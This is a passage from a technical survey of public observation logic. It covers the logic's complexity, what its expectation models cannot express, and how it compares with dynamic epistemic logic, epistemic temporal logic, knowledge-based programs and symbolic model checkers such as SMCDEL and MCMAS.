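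Observations again select the leaves that share a position, so that the formula can check that they agree on its symbol. The printed formula does not require the root to allow these observations, so the check can be vacuously true. The tiling formula from 2023 includes the missing condition, and adding it here repairs the proof. Satisfiability for POL is therefore 2EXPTIME-hard, so every correct algorithm takes doubly exponential time on some formulas.

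### Iterated announcements

No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every formula of public announcement logic once the formulas can express that people repeat an announcement any finite number of times. *Muddy Waters* (2025), a paper on a puzzle about gnomes with coloured hats, gives this undecidability as a reason why such repetition is rare in dynamic epistemic logic.

Ghosh attributes the difference from POL to the fact that announcements can be about knowledge. Repeating an announcement such as "nobody knows yet" can be informative each time, as in the muddy children puzzle. Observations in POL are only about events, and each world's expectation determines in advance which events it allows. Van Ditmarsch and French had also shown that a logic with operators for "after some announcement" is decidable if the announcements do not mention knowledge.

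This makes it plausible that POL is decidable too. With one agent, a repaired proof could record which combinations of closure formulas occur among the surviving worlds, without counting the worlds. With several agents, these combinations would also have to include what each agent considers possible about the others, and their number could grow by another exponential with each level of nesting. Ghosh and colleagues note that satisfiability for a related logic of knowledge and time is non-elementary, so no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds its running time. The complexity of POL with several agents could therefore be higher than 2EXPTIME.

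## What the check leaves out, and how it compares with other methods

Model checking for POL always gives an answer in principle, but only about what an expectation model can describe. Some ordinary situations fall outside such models. Other logics can describe some of these, but checking them usually takes more computation.

### Steps that only one agent sees

Every agent in POL sees every event. Suppose the farming drone is seeking water and moves right twice, but agent b looks away during the second step. Agent a can rule out the power world t, which allows only one step up or right. Agent b has seen only one step and should still consider t possible.

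The updated model either contains t or doesn't, so it cannot represent both agents correctly. POL removes t, which makes K_b water true, so b opens the valve without having seen enough to justify it. In the model, a also knows that b knows, which is false. Chakraborty and colleagues list private observations as future work.

### Facts that change

Observations in POL never change facts. Suppose the fact "water" means that the drone is seeking water. If the drone finds water, fills its tank and then flies to the power supply, "water" stays true for the whole flight. Ghosh points out that ¬p ∧ ⟨a⟩p is unsatisfiable for the same reason.

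A modeller can get around this by representing the changing fact as an event that is possible only while the fact is true. Let F stand for filling the tank, and let w be an extra letter that never occurs on a real flight. The expectation could be

`(R+U)*(w+F(L+D)*)`.

The formula ⟨w⟩⊤ is true before the drone fills its tank, because w is possible, and false after F. K_a⟨w⟩⊤ means that agent a knows the drone is still seeking water, and its truth value can change during the flight. The expressions in the user's questions must leave out w, or the checker will include flights that cannot happen.

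### A misleading light

Even the version of the traffic model that allows for any starting point can mislead the traveller if the expectation at the actual world leaves something out. Suppose she is in France, where a temporary light at road works shows amber after red. The observation ra then removes the French world, so in the model she knows that she is not in France, although she is. If ra fitted no world, she could tell that the model was wrong, but it still fits another world.

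### Patterns that require counting

A finite automaton cannot count without limit, so no regular expression can require a drone to fly equal numbers of steps out and back for every distance. Suppose an agent's own drone flies some number of steps right (R), the same number left (L), and lands (h), while a stranger's drone may land anywhere. An agent that sees RRRLLh should conclude that the drone is a stranger's. But the approximation `RR*LL*h` also matches RRRLLh, so with it the agent cannot rule out its own drone.

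A limit on the distance solves the problem. For at most three steps out, the expression is

`R(ε+R(ε+RL)L)Lh`.

For at most 20 steps, an expression of the same kind needs 41 letters.

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest richer descriptions of expectations, such as context-free grammars, which can require two counts to be equal, whatever their size. But allowing all such grammars would make model checking undecidable. In the two-world model with the expectations `Σ*#` and `π#`, the formula ⟨Σ*#⟩K_i p is true exactly when some word does not match π. Checking whether such a word exists is PSPACE-complete when π is a regular expression, but when π is a context-free grammar, no algorithm can do it in every case.

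A narrower class of grammars might work, where each letter either always raises the count or always lowers it, as R and L do here. Automata for the languages these grammars generate can be combined and complemented if all worlds agree on which letters raise the count.

### Twenty yes-or-no facts

The input to the checker lists every world. Suppose a drone flies along a row of plots, hovering over each dry one and passing the others. For an agent who knows nothing about the soil, every combination of dry and moist plots is possible, so each extra plot doubles the number of worlds. With n plots, the automaton at each world has n+1 states. The table gives the memory used by mcPOL, the general checking algorithm.

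| Plots | Worlds | One updated model | Midpoint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 kilobytes | 16 megabytes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.8 megabytes | 61 terabytes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 4.2 gigabytes | 140 million terabytes |

The algorithm uses memory polynomial in the size of the listed model, but that size is exponential in the number of plots. Checking one fixed flight over 20 plots is still easy, since it takes at most about 21 million updates of a single world, but searching for a flight with a given effect is much harder.

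Uncertainty about the protocol multiplies the number of worlds further. If the agent also does not know whether hovering means dry or moist, the number doubles. Writing the protocol as a short expression does not reduce it, because the model that contains the expression must still list every combination.

### What other logics can express, and their cost

The table compares POL with other logics of changing knowledge. Except in the last row, the complexity results are for models that list their worlds or states one by one.

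| Framework | What informs the agents | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement logic | a given truthful public statement | polynomial time |
| Arbitrary announcement logic | any truthful public statement | PSPACE-complete |
| POL | any public sequence that fits a given expression and the current world's expectation | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamic epistemic logic | a given event, which may be private | PSPACE-complete |
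| Dynamic epistemic logic with unbounded repetition | any finite sequence of such events | undecidable |
| Epistemic temporal logic with perfect recall | everything each agent has seen of a running system | non-elementary |
| Knowledge-based programs | actions that depend on what agents know | PSPACE-complete without loops, undecidable with them |

Arbitrary announcement logic can express that some truthful announcement would make φ true. Chakraborty and colleagues consider it close to POL because both involve searching through possible events, but it doesn't use expectations to restrict the search. In the secret-message model, where somebody has made a decision (d), announcing d would inform the attacker. But POL's formula ⟨Σ*⟩K_A d is false at s, because the sender can send only m there, and m is also possible in a world where d is false. The POL formula is the better secrecy check if the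 attacker can learn only from the messages.

### Why repetition is harmless in POL

In dynamic epistemic logic, private events can enlarge a model because each new world is a pair of an old world and an event that may have happened there. Suppose two computers are connected by a line that can lose messages. One sends the news that p is true, the other confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. The model needs a separate world for each message that may have been the last to arrive, because these worlds differ in what the computers know about each other's knowledge. The number of worlds therefore grows without limit.

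Epistemic planning with such events is undecidable in general. Ghosh attributes this to the unlimited growth of the models, but growth alone does not make planning undecidable. In *Automata Techniques for Epistemic Protocol Synthesis*, Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) study events whose conditions and effects involve only facts, not knowledge. Planning with these events is decidable, even though they may be private and the models can grow without limit.

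What can happen next in a world depends only on which facts are true there. With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a finite automaton with 2ⁿ+1 states can describe all possible sequences of events. To handle knowledge, the algorithm builds a larger automaton for each level of nesting in the goal, and each one tracks sets of states. If the knowledge operators are nested k deep, the running time is bounded by k+1 stacked exponentials. The final automaton accepts exactly the plans that work.

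POL avoids this growth. An observation never adds worlds, and each regular expression has only finitely many residues, so even infinitely many observations lead to only finitely many updated models. Both conditions matter. With a context-free expectation, the number of worlds still never grows, but there can be infinitely many residues, and the undecidability result above applies.

Model checking on a finite model stays decidable with repeated public announcements for a similar reason. Each announcement either removes at least one world or changes nothing, so at most n−1 announcements can have an effect in a model with n worlds. Satisfiability, where no model is given, is undecidable for public announcement logic with repetition.

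### Turning expectations into facts

One can also translate expectation models into dynamic epistemic logic, because events in that logic can change facts. The translation introduces a fact for each state of each world's automaton. Each letter becomes a public event that can happen in a world if the automaton there has a transition for that letter from its current state. The event updates the facts that record the automaton's state.

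In the original traffic model, let s0, s1 and s2 be the states of the French automaton, and t0, t1 and t2 the states of the other automaton. At the start, s0 is true in the French world and t0 is true in the other world.

| Event | Possible if one of these is true | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| green | s0, s1, s2, t0, t1 | s1 if s0, s1 or s2 was true; t1 if t0 or t1 was true |
| amber | any of the six | s2 if s0, s1 or s2 was true; t2 if t0 or t1 was true; t0 if t2 was true |
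| red | s2, t2 | s2 and t2 keep their values |

All other facts in the table become false. After green, amber and red, s2 is true in the French world and t2 is true in the other world. A second green is then possible only in the French world, so observing it eliminates the other world, as in POL.

These conditions and effects do not involve knowledge, so the method of Aucher and colleagues applies. It needs more computation than mcPOL, but it also covers private observations. For example, b may see that the drone moves without seeing the direction. The four steps are then events that a can tell apart but b cannot. Searching for a plan of any length therefore remains decidable if we add private observations of this kind to POL, at least when the goal contains no further observation operators. We can also add events that change ordinary facts, such as whether the drone is seeking water, if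 their conditions mention only facts.

### Agents who remember what they saw

Epistemic temporal logic describes a running system and what each agent sees of it, using operators such as "at the next moment" and "always". Under synchronous perfect recall, an agent remembers everything it has seen and knows how many steps have passed, as POL's agents do.

*Reasoning about Changes of Observational Power in Logics of Knowledge and Time* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2019) reports that model checking with perfect recall is non-elementary, and that the known algorithms need up to k stacked exponentials for k nested knowledge operators. If the agents have no memory, adding knowledge operators does not increase the complexity.

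A checker can track one agent's knowledge by storing the set of states that the agent considers possible. After each step, it finds the successors of these states and keeps those that look the same to the agent as the actual new state. A system with ten states has 1,023 nonempty sets of states. To track what one agent knows about another's knowledge, the checker may need sets of such sets, and there are roughly 10³⁰⁸ of these.

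In POL, all agents see the same events, so a single list of surviving worlds and residues is enough for every agent and every depth of nesting. This is why nested knowledge does not add exponentials.

Barrière and colleagues add an operator for an agent who changes what she can see, and use a security example to show why it matters. A system with two clearance levels hides a secret p from users who stay at one level. But a user can learn p by starting at the first level, where she narrows the current state down to two candidates, and then switching to the second, which leaves only the candidate where p is true. POL cannot express this attack because its agents always see every event.

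However, POL can express a kind of counting that ordinary linear temporal logic cannot. Ghosh notes that ⟨(aa)*⟩φ means φ holds after some even number of events, and that linear temporal logic has no formula for this, with or without knowledge operators.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work continues to look for cases of perfect recall that are easier to check. In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) consider formulas in which nested knowledge operators all refer to the same agent. These formulas can express whether an observer can detect a past fault or discover a secret. They prove that model checking for these formulas is EXPSPACE-complete, so it needs exponential memory rather than a tower of exponentials.

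According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a checker for temporal logic usually turns the negated formula into an automaton and looks for an execution that both the automaton and the system allow. If the formula contains knowledge operators, the automaton also depends on the system, because what an agent knows depends on which other executions are possible.

In both cases, one automaton describes all the possible executions. A modeller could represent uncertainty about a protocol by adding an unseen first step that selects the protocol. In the traffic example, this step would decide whether the traveller is in France. POL gives each world its own expectation, but neither work does this, nor do the models that Behnke and colleagues studied in 2025.

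### Programs that act on knowledge

Expectations in POL are fixed before anyone observes anything, whereas an agent's actions in a knowledge-based program depend on what it knows. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis*, give the example of two robots that start at opposite ends of a track with positions 0 to 10. They have to meet at position 2 or beyond without colliding. Robot A's rule is to keep moving until it knows it has reached at least position 2.

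The same rule leads to different behaviour with different sensors. If A's sensor is exact, A stops at position 2. If the reading can be wrong by one, a reading of 2 might mean position 1, so A waits for a reading of at least 3 and may stop at position 2, 3 or 4.

Working out such behaviour is difficult because the robots' knowledge determines their actions, and their actions affect what they can know. Even deciding whether a knowledge-based program has an implementation is intractable. EPL avoids the circularity because its rules can depend only on facts.

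Chakraborty and colleagues also compare POL with a planning framework by Saffidine and colleagues, in which every agent runs a knowledge-based program and everybody knows all the programs. In POL, agents can be unsure about each other's protocols.

### Checkers that do not list the worlds

Symbolic model checkers handle the growth in the number of worlds by describing a model with variables and rules. *SMCDEL* is a symbolic model checker for dynamic epistemic logic. Its input for the muddy children puzzle consists of one variable per child, a law that the worlds must satisfy, and the variables that each child can see. For 20 children, the input needs 20 variables instead of more than a million worlds.

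SMCDEL turns questions about knowledge into propositional formulas. Let 1, 2 and 3 mean that Alice, Bob and Carol are dirty. After the father says that at least one child is dirty, the law is 1 ∨ 2 ∨ 3. Alice sees only the other two, so she knows that she is dirty if the law implies 1 whichever value 1 has:

- If 1 is true, the implication holds.
- If 1 is false, the law becomes 2 ∨ 3, so the implication holds only if 2 and 3 are both false.

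The formula K_Alice 1 therefore reduces to ¬2 ∧ ¬3, which means that Alice sees two clean foreheads. If nobody steps forward, the checker negates this formula and the corresponding ones for Bob and Carol, and adds the negations to the law. The new law allows exactly the worlds with at least two dirty children.

SMCDEL stores such laws as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs of yes-or-no tests on the variables, with identical parts merged and tests that don't affect the result left out. *Symbolic model checking for dynamic epistemic logic* (van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues, 2015) reports that SMCDEL solves well-known puzzles much faster than earlier checkers for this logic.

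The size of the diagrams depends on the problem. Miedema and Gattinger (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles*, tested variants that leave out variables with a forced value, such as those that must be false. They measured the size of the law after each announcement in three puzzles, including the muddy children, and found that the right variant can use significantly less memory than BDDs.

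Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi's *MCMAS* presents a symbolic checker for multi-agent systems that handles time, knowledge and strategies. In MCMAS, an agent's knowledge depends on its current local state, so the agent remembers only what the modeller stores there. A traveller who sees only the current light does not know that she is in France after garg, because a green light can also occur elsewhere. In the original traffic model, storing the previous light as well is enough, since green directly after red occurs only in France.

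Neither SMCDEL nor MCMAS has expectations built in, but one could probably use the translation into facts to apply symbolic methods to POL. The example with 20 plots needs 20 variables for the soil and five for the drone's position. Hovering is possible only if the current plot is dry, and each event advances the position by one. After the drone has passed k plots, the law needs to record only the position and the state of those k plots, so its diagram stays small. Nobody seems to have tried this for POL.

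Model checking on symbolic descriptions is still hard in the worst case, since it is already PSPACE-complete for plain epistemic logic. Behnke and colleagues show that adding public announcements or private events does not raise the complexity. Their hardness proof uses agents who each see every variable except one. If x is the variable agent i cannot see, K_i works like "for all values of x" and K̂_i like "for some value of x".

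They also describe a trade-off between time and memory. A checker that goes through the possible worlds one at a time, without storing them, needs little memory but may take exponential time. A checker that uses BDDs may need exponential memory instead. For example, announcing

(p₁ ∧ p₂₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ p₂₂) ∨ … ∨ (p₂₀ ∧ p₄₀)

produces a diagram with at least 2²¹ nodes, about two million, if the variables are tested in numerical order. Testing p₁ and p₂₁ next to each other, then p₂ and p₂₂, and so on, reduces this to 42 nodes.
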